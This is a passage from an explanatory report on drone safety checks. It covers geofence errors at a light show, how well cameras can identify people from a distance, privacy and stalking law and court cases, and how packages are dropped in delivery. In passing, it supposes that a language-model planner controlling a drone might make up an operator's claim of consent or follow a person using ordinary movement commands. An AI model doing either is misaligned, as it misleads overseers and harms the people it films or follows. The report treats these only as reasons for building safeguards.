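The heading error also put the show's geofence too close to the audience. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced its standard geofence buffer from 5 m to 1 m, but the pilot's laptop still used the old setting, which let drones fly further out. A drone could therefore pass the geofence check while flying closer to the crowd than the company intended.

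A correct fence would have given the spectators more room, but it might not have protected the boy. The drones collided while following the paths their software had given them, and a drone that loses control after a collision may be unable to respond to a fence. The preliminary report does not establish whether the drone that hit him had crossed the boundary. A check for people directly below might not have helped either, because the drone flew sideways into the audience.

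The more direct remedy was to have someone else check the settings. The NTSB found that the errors went unnoticed because Sky Elements had no formal process for this. The company has since added set-up time, pilot training and a check by a chief pilot or second-in-command before launch. The FAA suspended one pilot's licence because of the show and another's for flying over people at an American football game in Baltimore the previous month.

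Even a correctly placed fence can make a drone fall. The AAIB investigated a British show with 540 drones in which one, the same model as those in Orlando, climbed out of formation. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted its position and altitude estimates, so it wrongly registered a descent and applied more thrust. The drone left the geofence and reached 196 m, where its motors automatically cut out. The organisers had kept a 60 m strip around the show clear of people, but the drone landed in a hedge 50 m beyond that strip.

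## When does a hovering drone invade privacy?

A drone that flies perfectly can still harm people by filming them. WFAE (2014), a public radio station, reported on a couple whose home had picture windows. When a drone with a camera hovered outside, they both hid behind their furniture. They could not tell what the camera was recording.

### What a camera records from 60 metres

Suppose a drone hovers over a public street, 60 m from a bedroom window. What it records depends on its lens. Manufacturers describe lenses by their equivalent focal length, which is the focal length that would give the same view on a camera with a sensor 36 mm wide. At a distance D, a lens with equivalent focal length f covers a width of 36D/f. If the image is N pixels wide, each pixel covers

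s = 36D/(fN).

With a 166 mm lens and an image 4,000 pixels wide, the view is 13 m across and each pixel covers about 3 mm, so a face 16 cm wide would span about 49 pixels. The face detector in *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025), a system that lets bystanders tell a camera to blur their faces, needs only about 20 pixels.

| Equivalent focal length | Width of the view at 60 m | Width covered by one pixel | Pixels across a face |
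|---|---|---|---|
| 24 mm | 90 m | 23 mm | 7 |
| 70 mm | 31 m | 8 mm | 21 |
| 166 mm | 13 m | 3 mm | 49 |

The drone is in the same place in all three rows, and it could be complying with the UK's 50 m rule. Someone at the window is a smudge with the 24 mm lens, but the 166 mm lens would probably show who they are and what they are wearing. Reflections in the glass, a dark room or vibration would make the picture worse, so the 3 mm figure is a best case.

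Camera direction matters as much as the lens. The 166 mm view is only about 12 degrees wide, so turning the camera 10 degrees can take the window out of the picture without moving the drone.

How long the drone films the window also matters. Flying down the street at 10 m/s with its camera pointing sideways, the drone has the window in view for 1.3 seconds, or about 40 frames of ordinary video. Ten minutes of hovering gives 18,000 frames. A single frame can be enough to humiliate someone, so a time limit can't prevent every intrusion, but longer footage also shows who visits, what the residents do and when the house is empty. *Responsible AI for Earth Observation* (2024) lists behaviour, location, association with other people and secluded places such as back gardens among the things that drone images can expose.

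### What the law makes decisive

Aviation regulators mostly leave privacy to other laws, so a guard based only on aviation rules would have no privacy check.

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The leading case on low-flying aircraft is *Florida v. Riley* (1989). A sheriff's officer circled twice over a man's land in a helicopter at 400 feet. Through gaps in a greenhouse roof, he saw what he thought was marijuana. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he had not needed a warrant, but no majority agreed on the reason.

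Four justices relied mainly on altitude. The helicopter was flying at a legal altitude, so any member of the public could have seen the same thing from the same place. The justices also noted that the officer had looked with the naked eye, seen no intimate details and caused no undue noise, wind or dust.

Justice O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, objected that flight rules exist to promote air safety, not to protect privacy. She asked whether the public flies at the aircraft's height often enough to make an expectation of privacy unreasonable. She thought that flights at 400 feet were common enough, but that helicopters circling over a home below that height might not be.

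Because of the 400-foot ceiling, almost every US drone flight takes place in the airspace where O'Connor left the question open. Her test could weaken privacy over time, because routine drone flights over gardens would make it harder to expect privacy there. A small drone with a long lens comes close to the silent helicopter that Justice Brennan imagined in his dissent, which police could hover over a patio to find out what people were reading and who had come to dinner.

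Courts have said little about drone surveillance. *Peeping Town* (Massa, 2025) reports that no court had considered it under the Fourth Amendment before a Michigan dispute in which a township flew a drone over Todd and Heather Maxon's property to photograph an alleged zoning violation. In *Long Lake Tp. v. Maxon* (2024), the Michigan Supreme Court did not decide whether the flights violated the Fourth Amendment. It ruled 7–0 that the township could use the photographs either way, because the rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence did not apply to this civil case (Insurance Journal, 2024). The couple's lawyers stressed that the township flew the drone repeatedly (Institute for Justice, *Michigan Supreme Court Creates Giant Loophole for Warrantless Surveillance*, 2024). Checking the drone's position at a single moment would not reveal repeated flights.

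The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private neighbour. State surveillance and voyeurism laws may, but they vary. Voyeurism offences generally depend on the watcher's intent and on whether the person watched could expect privacy, and a guard cannot directly measure either.

Whether a hovering drone breaks European data-protection law depends first on what it records. As *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) explains, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats images that can identify someone as personal data and allows only the collection that a purpose requires. If a roof inspector's video also shows the neighbour's bedroom in detail, it probably contains more than the job needs, wherever the drone was. A wide lens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou warn that AI models may infer who someone is from clothes,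 body shape and surroundings even when the face is hidden.

### How people on the ground judge drones

Bajde, Woermann and colleagues tested how people reacted to real drones in Denmark (*Public reactions to drone use in residential and public areas*, 2017). In one experiment, 72 people, mostly students, were playing games or taking an IQ test outdoors when a drone arrived unannounced. For some groups, it was a toy drone with a visible pilot. For others, it was a large commercial drone that passed at 75, 50 and 20 m and then hovered over them.

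People glanced up at a distant drone and went back to what they were doing. When it came close or lingered, they watched it longer, complained and looked around for the pilot. When the researchers hid the pilot, some participants kept searching and others suspected another member of the research team of flying it. Participants said they would accept a drone almost anywhere if they knew it was helping to save lives, and would reject one flown by someone they did not trust, whatever its size or flight pattern.

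The large drone always hovered after the low passes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of hovering from the effect of the drone having already come close. The participants also relaxed once they guessed that the drone was part of the study, a reassurance that strangers in a park would not have.

In a second study, the researchers flew the large drone over the gardens of 16 residents aged 24 to 83. Few objected at 75 m, some did at 50 m, and virtually all had concerns at 25 m. Noise matters too. In *Researchers test people's reactions to drones*, Jørgensen quotes Bajde as saying that a drone without a camera can disturb people just as much as one with a camera.

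A minimum height would therefore help more with noise than with filming. One resident, Ellen, thought a drone at 75 m could get only a rough overview, though she suspected this was naive. A camera with a 166 mm lens would record her at about 4 mm per pixel from that distance. People also judged height badly. Some participants in the outdoor experiment thought the drone was 5 m up when it was at 25 m. Complaints from the ground are thus poor evidence that a pilot has broken a height limit.

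For *Flying Eyes and Hidden Controllers* (2016), Wang, Xia and colleagues interviewed 16 people in Syracuse, New York, most of them students. Nearly all hated the idea of a drone looking through their windows. Some also objected to being followed, which needs a different kind of check. When the researchers described five uses of drones, all 16 expected a delivery drone to fly close to their home, which they considered private, yet most liked the idea. Four considered a shopping mall private, and one of them said she did not want a drone to record her conversations with friends there. For these people, the drone's purpose often mattered more than its distance from their home.

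Several interviewees found drones worse than phones because they could not confront the operator. If a stranger photographs someone with a phone, that person can walk over and ask the stranger to delete the picture. A drone can film from far away and leave, and its operator may be out of sight. The interviewees were also more comfortable with security cameras, which stay in one place, often have a sign and serve a purpose that people understand.

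Blind people are even less certain whether a hovering drone is watching them. In interviews for *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), people with visual impairments were distressed that someone could watch them through a drone they could not see. One did not want a drone hovering above his head and asked why it was there and whether it was observing him.

These interview samples are small and do not represent the public, but their findings fit other research. *A Drone by Any Other Name* (PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues, 2018) found that a drone's purpose and the trustworthiness of its user affect public support, while what the drone is called does not. A guard can measure loitering and check whether a camera is recording, but it has no way to measure trust, and someone has to tell it the drone's purpose.

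### No-hover zones, camera limits and blurring

Wang's *Drone Privacy* summarises two larger survey rounds on which protections people want, one with 385 bystanders and 71 drone operators and the other with 332 and 98. Owner registration, no-fly zones and automatic face blurring looked the most promising. Registration helps to trace an operator, but both bystanders and operators pointed out that it does not protect privacy directly. No-fly zones and face blurring could stop an intrusion before or while it happens.

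A ban on hovering near homes is easy to add to a geofence, but choosing the distance is difficult. Suppose the aim is to keep faces below 20 pixels, so that each pixel covers at least 8 mm. A drone with a 24 mm lens would have to stay about 21 m from a window, and one with a 166 mm lens about 148 m. A zone of 148 m around every home would cover most of a town. *Privadome* (2022), which proposes a way to protect people from the cameras on delivery drones, also notes that a single radius doesn't account for resolution. It suggests setting the radius by the drone's make and model, but a drone with a zoom lens would then always have to keep the distance required at its longest zoom.

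The ban would also stop useful work. A drone inspecting a roof has to hover within a few metres of the house, often for several minutes. Someone who wanted to spy could avoid hovering by flying the drone slowly back and forth. A rule that limits the total time a window is in view would be harder to evade.

Such a rule requires the guard to track the camera as well as the aircraft. *Privadome* calculates whether a person is in the camera's field of view. If the camera sits on a gimbal, a mount that turns independently of the drone, the calculation also needs the gimbal's angles. In the horizontal plane, a window's centre is in view when the angle θ between the camera's direction and the line to the window satisfies

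θ ≤ arctan(18/f),

which is about 37 degrees for a 24 mm lens and 6 degrees for a 166 mm lens. The guard could then refuse a command to pan or zoom that would bring a bedroom into close view, provided that it had a map of windows or could recognise them. It would have to include every camera on board. *Privadome* points out that the downward-facing camera that many drones use to sense their own movement also films anyone directly below.

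Camera limits work better for a drone passing a house than for one inspecting it. At 5 m, a 24 mm lens gives a view 7.5 m wide at about 2 mm per pixel, which is finer detail than the 166 mm lens gives from 60 m. If a damaged gutter runs just above a bedroom window, almost any useful picture of the gutter will include the window. Better planning can still help protect the neighbours' privacy. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of drone systems that use language models, argues that a flight path should avoid exposing areas that the task does not involve. For a roof inspection, the planner could route the drone so that its camera points away from the house next door.

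A drone can keep filming while software blurs the sensitive parts of the picture. *No Peeking through My Windows* (2019) describes software that finds windows in drone video and scrambles them, using an inexpensive computer small enough for the drone to carry. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method, tested on ground robots and on a drone over a city. The user writes a rule, such as "whenever a person is present, show no face". A detector looks for faces in each frame, and the software converts the detector's confidence into a lower bound on the probability that the frame obeys the rule. If the bound for the video so far is too low, the software hides more objects.

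The method concealed an average of 97% of sensitive objects in test videos of people. It processed about 14 frames per second on a graphics processor when checking for one kind of object. A ground robot drove just as well with the blurring on, which suggests that hiding faces need not interfere with avoiding people.

Its guarantee is less useful for a long hover. The bound for a whole video is the bound for the earlier frames multiplied by the bound for the new one:

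P_k = P_(k−1) × q_k.

Ten minutes of video at 14 frames per second is 8,400 frames. If each frame has a lower bound of 99.9%, the bound for the whole video is about 0.02%. Keeping it above 80%, the threshold in the demonstrations, would require about 99.997% per frame. Actual performance may be much better than the bound, but the test videos had at most 200 frames, or about 14 seconds at that rate. Choi and colleagues' method also could not handle rules about actions, such as hiding anyone who is eating, so a rule about someone undressing would presumably fail.

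*On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* notes that researchers have re-identified people even in blurred images, and proposes deleting the images on the device and sending out only a text description. That is safer for a security alert but doesn't help a customer who wants pictures of a roof. Blurring also needs to happen before anyone receives the video. If the planner is a language model on a company's servers and gets the raw frames, blurring the final video protects the resident only from people who watch that version. Blurring wouldn't have reassured the couple behind their furniture, because they had no way to know about it.

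### What consent would look like to a guard

Many close flights are acceptable because someone has agreed to them. A sentence in the operator's request, such as "the neighbours don't mind", is only the operator's claim, and the planner could misread it or make it up. The guard would need a separate record of the agreement that it can check and that neither the operator nor the planner can alter. The record should state who may fly and when, which home and which sides of it the drone may film, what they may record, and how the resident can withdraw consent.

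Consent also has to come from the right person. A homeowner who orders a roof inspection can agree to pictures of their own house, but not on behalf of a neighbour whose bedroom faces the roof. *FlyMeThrough* (2025), which used drones to map the insides of buildings, offers a practical model for shared places. Its guidelines include a list of no-fly areas, a schedule published at least 48 hours ahead so that tenants can leave or opt out, and automatic removal of faces from the recordings. The list and the schedule are easy to turn into rules for a guard. But opting out is weaker than consent, because a tenant who never saw the notice has not agreed to anything.

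Passers-by cannot sign up in advance. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou tested three ways for them to signal to a phone camera: a hand gesture, a flashing LED and a radio tag. The gesture worked only up to 3 m, and in about 9% of trials with six people moving around, the system registered a gesture nobody had made. The LED worked in 65% of trials at 10 m in bright light. The radio tag was more reliable but took about two seconds. To stop one person from signalling for another, the system compares the tag's distance with the distance estimated from the size of the face, and rejects the signal if they differ by more than 10%.

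That check is worth copying, but a drone 60 m away is far outside the tested range, and most people will not carry a tag or notice the drone in time to use one. A guard should therefore assume that anyone who has not responded refuses consent, and blur strangers by default. If a resident withdraws consent during a flight, the guard should turn the camera away and move the drone off, because the common failsafe of holding position would leave the drone hovering at the window.

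## When does following a person become stalking?

A drone can intrude on someone's life away from home by following them. Athletes, filmmakers and rescuers have good reasons to make a drone follow a person, and many camera drones can do it automatically.

### Two ways to follow

In the first method, the person carries a phone or beacon that transmits its GPS position, and the drone keeps a set distance from it. This normally requires cooperation, because someone has to switch the device on and carry it. But the signal shows only where the device is. InterAct's *Technology Safety Plan* (2024), a guide for survivors of abuse, warns readers who feel followed everywhere that they may have a tracker in their bag. A beacon is therefore weak evidence that the person carrying it agreed to be followed.

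The second method needs only the drone's camera. DJI, a Chinese drone maker, calls its version ActiveTrack. While testing a DJI Mavic 4 Pro, a reviewer for DroneXL (2025) dragged a box around their own image on the screen and tapped "ActiveTrack", and the drone followed them. On the smaller Mini 4 Pro, the mode supports people, vehicles and boats, according to the drone retailer heliguy. The operator selects the person on a screen, so that person doesn't have to agree or even notice.

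DJI's instructions used to be more restrictive. The *Mavic Pro User Manual*, for a drone released in 2016, told ActiveTrack users not to select an area containing people or animals. The warning was probably about reliability rather than privacy, since the same sentence mentions thin branches and glass.

A related mode, Spotlight, keeps the camera on a subject while the operator flies by hand. DroneXL's *DJI Mini 5 Pro Focus Track User Guide (POI, Spotlight and ActiveTrack)* (2025) explains that it also works on moving subjects. A guard that checked only for ActiveTrack would miss an operator following someone this way. It could also miss a language-model planner following someone. If told to "stay near the woman in the red coat", the planner might call a follow tool once, or look up her position every few seconds and issue ordinary movement commands.

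### A pattern made of lawful flights

Suppose a woman runs around an otherwise empty park for 30 minutes every weekday morning. A man on a bench can see the whole park, and his drone follows 60 m behind her at a height of 40 m. It stays inside the geofence, below the altitude limit and further from her than the UK's 50 m rule requires. After two weeks, it has followed her for five hours. A guard that checked the drone's position ten times a second would have made 180,000 checks without finding a violation.

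If she had hired him to film her training, the drone's positions would be the same. The flights are harmful because they are long, repeated, and made without her consent.

Even a guard that kept a history of each flight could miss the pattern. A small drone typically needs a new battery after about half an hour, and if the guard's history is erased when the drone restarts, the guard will have no record of earlier mornings. The planner has the same problem if each request begins a new conversation, because the model then has no record that the man has already made the same request nine times.

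### What stalking laws count

Stalking laws cover a "course of conduct", meaning several acts taken together. The Kansas Legislature's *Protection from Stalking Act* (2016) is unusually explicit about drones. It defines harassment as a knowing and intentional course of conduct that targets a specific person, seriously alarms, annoys, torments or terrorises them, and serves no legitimate purpose. Intentional harassment becomes stalking when it puts the person in reasonable fear for their safety. A course of conduct needs at least two acts, and drone flights over or near a home or an occupied vehicle count.

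The law's definition of a drone, published by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, includes aircraft that fly autonomously. The law would therefore still cover flights controlled by a language model, although a court would have to decide what the person giving the instructions intended.

A guard with the right memory could count acts, but it has no way to measure fear.

The two-act minimum also makes the legal test a poor model for software. In 2015, a drone hovered around a woman outside a bar in Tampa, Florida, followed her to her car and crashed on top of it. Butler's *Florida Law Catches Up to Stalking Drones* (2022), a law firm's article, points out that the state's stalking law would not have helped her, because an injunction requires at least two incidents. A later Florida law restricting drone surveillance has no such minimum, but it concerns images of private property and the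 people on it, and Butler could not find any civil suits brought under it in seven years.

A guard that used the legal definition of stalking would always permit the first incident. A better guard would check whether the person has agreed to be followed.

Courts can also work with vaguer definitions than a programmer can. SPARC's *2023 Compilation of US Stalking Statutes* (2023), from a US centre that specialises in stalking, cites an Alabama ruling that jurors can convict without agreeing on which events took place. A programmer has to decide in advance how closely and for how long a drone must follow someone before the following counts as an incident.

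### Cases that reached the courts

The Harrisonburg Citizen's *What happens when a drone stalks you?* describes how a drone pursued a woman around her farm in Rockingham County, Virginia, in the summer of 2024, sometimes five times in a day. It followed her through her orchard, flew within 20 feet of her and hovered outside her windows until the family covered them with sheets. Sometimes it left and came back 20 minutes later. When she called the police, they at first told her they could do nothing, as they had after similar flights in 2020.

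Her partner found the first clue when he tried to connect his phone to the drone's Wi-Fi and saw that the network's name contained the drone's Remote ID number. Investigators still had to establish a pattern and show intent. They borrowed a tower that detects drone signals and drew a geofence around the property, so that they were alerted each time the drone entered. The repeated entries helped to prove stalking, although a single entry would have proved little.

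Police then seized a drone whose flight data matched the tower's. Its pilot, a neighbour with a commercial drone licence, pleaded guilty to six of eight charges. He received a two-year suspended sentence and a year of supervised probation, during which he may not fly drones or contact the woman. A guilty plea doesn't bind other courts, so the case is mainly useful as an example for training police, although Police1's *What happens when a drone stalks you?* (2025) says it set a precedent.

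In several other cases, the drone was only part of the stalking:

- In Wales, a man repeatedly used a drone to watch the house where his ex-partner was living. He had also followed her by car and made threats at the house. Magistrates jailed him for 16 weeks and had the drone destroyed, according to BBC News' *Drone stalker jailed for spying on ex-girlfriend*.
- In Florida, a mother said that her children's father had flown a drone over her home at least three times. Streets (2022) reports that she also accused him of driving past several times a day and threatening to kill her. Writing for the appeal court, Gross (2022), in *Charles Lee Rosaly vs Veronika Konecny*, upheld the order against stalking, except for its terms on contact with the children.
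- In Scotland, a court convicted a man of stalking that included flying a drone around a farmhouse, slashing tyres and reporting a fake robbery, according to The Sunday Post.

These outcomes don't show whether the flights alone would have been enough. A conviction in Northern Ireland comes closer to showing that they could be. Armagh i's *Tassagh man convicted of stalking after using drone* reports that, after a contested hearing, a court found a man guilty of stalking his ex-partner in July 2025, when he used a drone to monitor her flat. In Italy, police arrested a man in July 2026 as he watched his ex-partner's movements from the fields around her home, and seized his drone. He had already received an official warning for harassing her, according to Di Pasquale (2026, *Si apposta nelle campagne e spia la ex con un drone, arrestato*).

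Stalking by drone is often hard to prove. FindLaw describes a Florida case in which a man allegedly told a lawyer that he was following her by drone. Her stalking claim failed, partly because she had no evidence that he had used one. Jackman and Hooper (2025), in *Techno-legal geographies*, held focus groups with 20 lawyers and asked them about a man who used drones to monitor his ex-partner. Participants worried that even a long history of flights might not meet the criminal standard of proof, and pointed out that it can be hard to establish who was flying the drone.

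The Welsh magistrates also banned the man indefinitely from possessing or using a drone in two named places. An ordinary geofence could enforce the ban on flying, because a court has already decided that his flights there are unacceptable. But the geofence would not protect his ex-partner elsewhere, and it would work only on a drone that had it installed.

### How common is it?

There seems to be no reliable figure for drone stalking. SPARC reports that 80% of stalking victims say their stalker used technology, but this covers all technology. *Increasing use of technology driving new forms of domestic abuse* (2022) describes a project by the universities of Portsmouth and Kent for the UK Home Office. The researchers reviewed 146 press reports and interviewed charity workers and police officers, according to ProPrivacy's *New forms of domestic abuse enabled by tracking technology*. They gave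 two examples of drone use, but none of their interviewees specifically mentioned drones.

This could mean that drone stalking is rarer than stalking through hacked accounts or hidden trackers, which seems likely. But Jackman and Hooper note that empirical studies of domestic violence have largely left drones out. Victims may also not report drone stalking. The woman in Virginia waited about two weeks before calling the police in 2024 because they had been unable to help her four years earlier.

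### Consent, time limits, alerts and identification

Asking the operator to approve the flight does not protect the person being followed when the operator is the stalker. The table compares four safeguards that could work even if the operator means harm.

| Safeguard | Filming an athlete | Search and rescue | Abusive operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent by gesture or paired phone | Easy to obtain before the start | A missing person may be unable to respond | May pressure the person or control their phone |
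| Time limit | Interrupts long routes | May cut off tracking before help arrives | Can return for another flight |
| Alert to the person followed | Harmless | Reassuring, if the person has a working phone | Warns the person but doesn't stop the drone |
| Broadcast identification | Little burden | Little burden | Helps police afterwards, if the drone complies |

Asking for consent is practical in sport. The gesture that Al Aaraj and Markopoulou tested worked only up to 3 m, but an athlete can stand that close to the drone before take-off. The drone then has to keep following the right person. *Person Following by Autonomous Robots* (2018), a survey of the technology, notes that people mostly use following drones for recreation in public and often crowded places, where the camera might switch to a stranger. If the athlete carried a paired phone, the drone could use it to check that it was still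 following the person who agreed.

Consent is less reliable in an abusive relationship. A partner may know the person's phone passcode, or the person may be afraid to refuse. Withdrawing consent could anger the operator, so it might be safer for the drone to end the session without giving a reason. Rescuers need an exemption from the consent rule, because a lost hiker may be unconscious. The exemption should depend on a credential issued to the rescue organisation, since anyone can type "this is a rescue" into a prompt.

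A time limit on following someone does not prevent repeated following unless it applies across flights. If a guard allowed ten minutes per flight, a drone that came five times a day could follow someone for nearly six hours a week without breaking the rule. Temporal logic can express a weekly limit precisely, but to enforce it, the guard might have to store strangers' faces, which would create another privacy problem. An operator could also evade the limit by using a second drone that did not share the first one's records.

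Alerts have the advantage of going to the person at risk. *Privadome* proposes a system in which drones report their identity and position to a regulator. The system combines this with a person's location to work out whether the drone's camera can see them. It uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their data, so the regulator does not learn where the person is.

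But a drone can have someone in view without following them, and in a town with many delivery drones, such alerts could be constant. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of UAVs* (2021) called it an open research problem to tell whether a drone is tracking someone. An alert would be more useful if it appeared only when the same drone had stayed near a phone in several places. That would require a history of the person's movements, though, which *Privadome* warns can reveal who someone is even without a name attached.

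Remote ID works even if the victim has no phone, but someone needs a receiver to pick up the signal. According to SPARC, most victims of stalking with technology know the person responsible, so the signal may be more useful as proof than for learning a name. The lawyers in Jackman and Hooper's study noted that people can ignore the registration rules. Identification therefore works best when the drone itself complies with the law but the operator uses it to break the law, as in Virginia.

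A guard could also record when each follow session began, how long it lasted and whether the target had consented. InterAct advises survivors to document incidents, because a series of incidents can show police or a court the pattern the law requires. A log the operator could not edit would provide some of that evidence. Police would have to find the drone to read the log. In Virginia, finding the drone took about two months from the woman's first call that summer.

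## What can go wrong when a drone drops something?

A drone can also hurt someone by dropping what it carries. A parcel can hit a person, land on a busy road or break open. A single command can cause a harmful drop, even while the drone is hovering legally.

### A release command has no coordinates

The software treats a release as a different kind of command from a movement. In the MAVLink protocol, these commands have seven slots for values. The command that repositions a drone uses three for latitude, longitude and altitude. The gripper command uses only two, one to identify the gripper and one for the action. Inside PX4, the gripper message contains only a timestamp and an instruction to grab or release. ArduPilot's *MAVLink Interface's Other Commands* lists the gripper command among those that "do not directly affect how a vehicle moves".

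A guard that checks only movements would therefore let a release through. It is also risky because ArduPilot's list includes the command that turns the geofence on and off.

Blocking the gripper command by name may not be enough either. MAVLink's *Payload Protocols* also describes generic commands that can control any kind of payload by setting one of the aircraft's outputs. The same command could tilt a camera on one drone and release a parcel on another, so the guard needs a record of what each output controls.

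Planned missions also separate the drone's position from the release command. In PX4's *Package Delivery Missions*, the operator first adds a waypoint where the package should be released, then a second item that opens the gripper. The second item can go "anywhere" on the map, because the drone releases the package at the waypoint. The operator must make sure the waypoint is a safe place for a drop. Documentation for an older version of PX4 shows two forms of the geofence check, one for the drone's measured position and one for a mission item, but neither has an input for where a falling object would land.

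Winches can be even harder for a guard to check. MAVLink groups winch commands with gripper commands, but PX4 does not yet support winches in delivery missions. In *Onboard In Mission Winch*, apparently a design record from the delivery company DroneUp, Melton (2025) concludes that the software must therefore split the mission into segments. If the winch command comes between two segments, a guard that approves only the flight plans will not check it.

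One MAVLink command sends the drone to a target location, makes it descend and then releases the payload, so a guard can compare the release point with the fence in advance. Only ArduPilot supports it, but developers who build tools for language models could copy the idea by offering one "deliver here" call instead of separate calls to fly and release. This would also prevent the planner from calling for the release while the drone is still on its way, which could otherwise happen if the flying tool reports success as soon as the autopilot accepts the command.

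### Where the object lands

Suppose a drone flying level at 10 m/s releases a 0.5 kg object from a height of 60 m. Without air resistance, the object falls for

t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 60 / 9.81) ≈ 3.5 s.

It keeps the drone's forward speed as it falls, so it lands about 10 × 3.5 = 35 m ahead of the release point. Its energy on impact is

E = mgh + ½mv² = (0.5 × 9.81 × 60) + (½ × 0.5 × 10²) ≈ 320 J.

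That is more than the 265 J of the 0.9 kg drone that fell from 30 m in the earlier example. A dense object may also do more harm than a flexible drone with the same energy.

If the drone is flying straight at its geofence and releases the object 20 m before the line, the object lands 15 m outside. The drone can stay inside by braking at 5 m/s², which would stop it within 10 m. Every position in its log would be within limits, so the geofence would never trigger.

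Dropping an object from a lower height and at a lower speed greatly reduces the danger. The table compares four releases of the same object, and the last column shows how far someone walking at 1.4 m/s would move before the object landed.

| Release | Fall time | Forward travel | Energy on impact | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m, flying at 10 m/s | 3.5 s | 35 m | 320 J | 5 m |
| 60 m, hovering | 3.5 s | 0 m | 294 J | 5 m |
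| 4 m, flying at 10 m/s | 0.9 s | 9 m | 45 J | 1.3 m |
| 4 m, hovering | 0.9 s | 0 m | 20 J | 1.3 m |

Stopping the drone before it drops an object from 60 m removes the object's forward travel but only 8% of its impact energy. Descending to 4 m before the drop removes most of that energy and leaves much less time for people to move into the object's path. A child running at 4 m/s could cover 14 m during the fall from 60 m.

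In still air, drag shortens a dropped object's forward travel and softens its impact, but wind can carry a light object some way in any direction. A guard should therefore check that a whole area is clear, rather than a single point, with a margin for wind and people's movement.

### The rules on dropping and delivering

US law bans drops from small drones only when they create an undue hazard to people or property. Under the wording in the eCFR, nobody may "allow an object to be dropped" in such a manner, which suggests that the rule also covers a parcel that comes loose by accident. Before each flight, the pilot must make sure that anything the drone carries is secure and does not make the aircraft harder to control.

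The rule sets no limits on height, weight or distance, so a programmer cannot copy a threshold from it. Dropping a bag of seed from a given height is probably legal over an empty field and probably illegal over a busy footpath.

The rules are stricter about what a drone may carry. It cannot carry hazardous material, even if it never releases it, and it must weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kg) at take-off, including cargo. An operator can check the weight with a scale, but has to know what is in the package to check for hazardous material.

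These rules exclude air carriers, which include the large delivery companies. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2026), which reviews drone delivery across the United States, describes the separate system for them. To carry other people's property for payment beyond the pilot's sight, a company needs an air carrier certificate under rules called Part 135. The FAA also approves where each company may operate, and the company must apply again to add a delivery area.

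The FAA's example conditions for the exemptions that drone delivery companies need require delivery areas to be free of hazardous obstructions and company manuals to state how far away non-participants must stay. In the areas where drones take off, land and load, the conditions also allow only participants to enter. Delivery areas have no such requirement, presumably because a company cannot control who walks into a customer's garden.

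Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final version of a new rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight was still under federal review, four days before its legal deadline. The FAA expects delivery companies to move to the new rule, but estimates that deliveries under it will begin one to two years after it is issued.

### How delivery companies release packages

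The FAA's assessment lists how each company's drones deliver a package. The table shows five of them, with the heaviest package each can carry.

| Drone | Heaviest package | Height at delivery | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon MK30 | 2.3 kg | 4 m | Drops the package |
| Wing Hummingbird 8000-A | 3.0 kg | 7 m | Lowers it on a cable |
| DroneUp PRISM V2 | 4.5 kg | 24 to 37 m | Lowers it on a cable |
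| Zipline P2 | 3.6 kg | 100 m | Lowers a container that steers itself with a propeller |
| Matternet M2 | 2.0 kg | Ground | Lands |

Amazon's method of dropping packages from a low hover is quick, but nobody can stop a package once it is falling. A package of the maximum weight would land at about 9 m/s with 88 J of energy. That is well below the 320 J in the worked example, but it could still injure someone underneath.

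A cable keeps the package under control until it reaches the ground, but lowering it takes 30 to 90 seconds in a typical delivery, according to the FAA. Someone who was 40 m away when the drone arrived could walk underneath it within half a minute, so checking for people only once, at the start, isn't enough. The drone also spends that time hovering over a home. If the cable broke just after lowering began, the package would fall from nearly the drone's height.

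Landing avoids the fall but brings the rotors down to where people are. Drones running PX4 stay armed by default when they land to deliver during a mission, which PX4's documentation warns is potentially dangerous. The documentation also warns against planning the sequence "land, release, return to launch", because PX4 disables the return command on the ground for safety reasons, so the drone would stay at the delivery point. None of these steps would break a position limit, and a language model could easily write the sequence because it is what a person would naturally ask for.

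Companies can also have people check the delivery area. An operating manual that appears to be from DroneUp has the crew do this for deliveries by winch. They first confirm that the pilot's tablet shows no warnings. They then look at the video of the delivery area, which is lit by a light on the drone, and announce "clear for delivery" over their voice link before anyone presses the button that starts the winch. If the area isn't clear, they order the drone home. This check is useful because the crew can see the actual garden just before the release, instead of relying on a map approved weeks earlier.

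In August 2026, an Amazon drone dropped a Texas customer's package into her swimming pool, according to Gunn (2026) in *Amazon drone drops package in swimming pool*. Landymore (2026), in *Amazon Delivery Drone Drops Package Directly Into Customer's Swimming Pool*, reported that it fell in the middle of the pool. The drone had found the right property, and a geofence drawn around the garden would have permitted the drop. A useful check would have needed to recognise water and anyone swimming in it.

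In November, a drone crashed into a garage in Huntington Woods, Michigan, after delivering a bottle of shampoo. *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage* (Javed and Austin, 2026) reported that the drone damaged the roof, and *Amazon delivery drone slams into Michigan roof* (Jackson, 2026) reported that the FAA was looking into the crash. Both Amazon models in the FAA's assessment can weigh more than 80 pounds (36 kg) at take-off, about 16 times as much as the heaviest package they carry. Each delivery brings a drone of that weight close to roofs, trees and people, so a check that considers only the falling package would miss the larger danger.

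### What a release check needs

A guard needs at least four kinds of information before it permits a release, and the drone's coordinates provide very little of it.

| Condition | What the guard needs | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| What the drone is carrying | Contents, weight and whether anything is still on board | A record made at loading, and a sensor |
| What is below | People, vehicles and the type of surface across the whole landing area | A camera or a person on site |
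| Height and speed | Values low enough for this payload and method | The autopilot |
| Who authorised the release | Approval for this payload, place and time | A record that the planner cannot edit |

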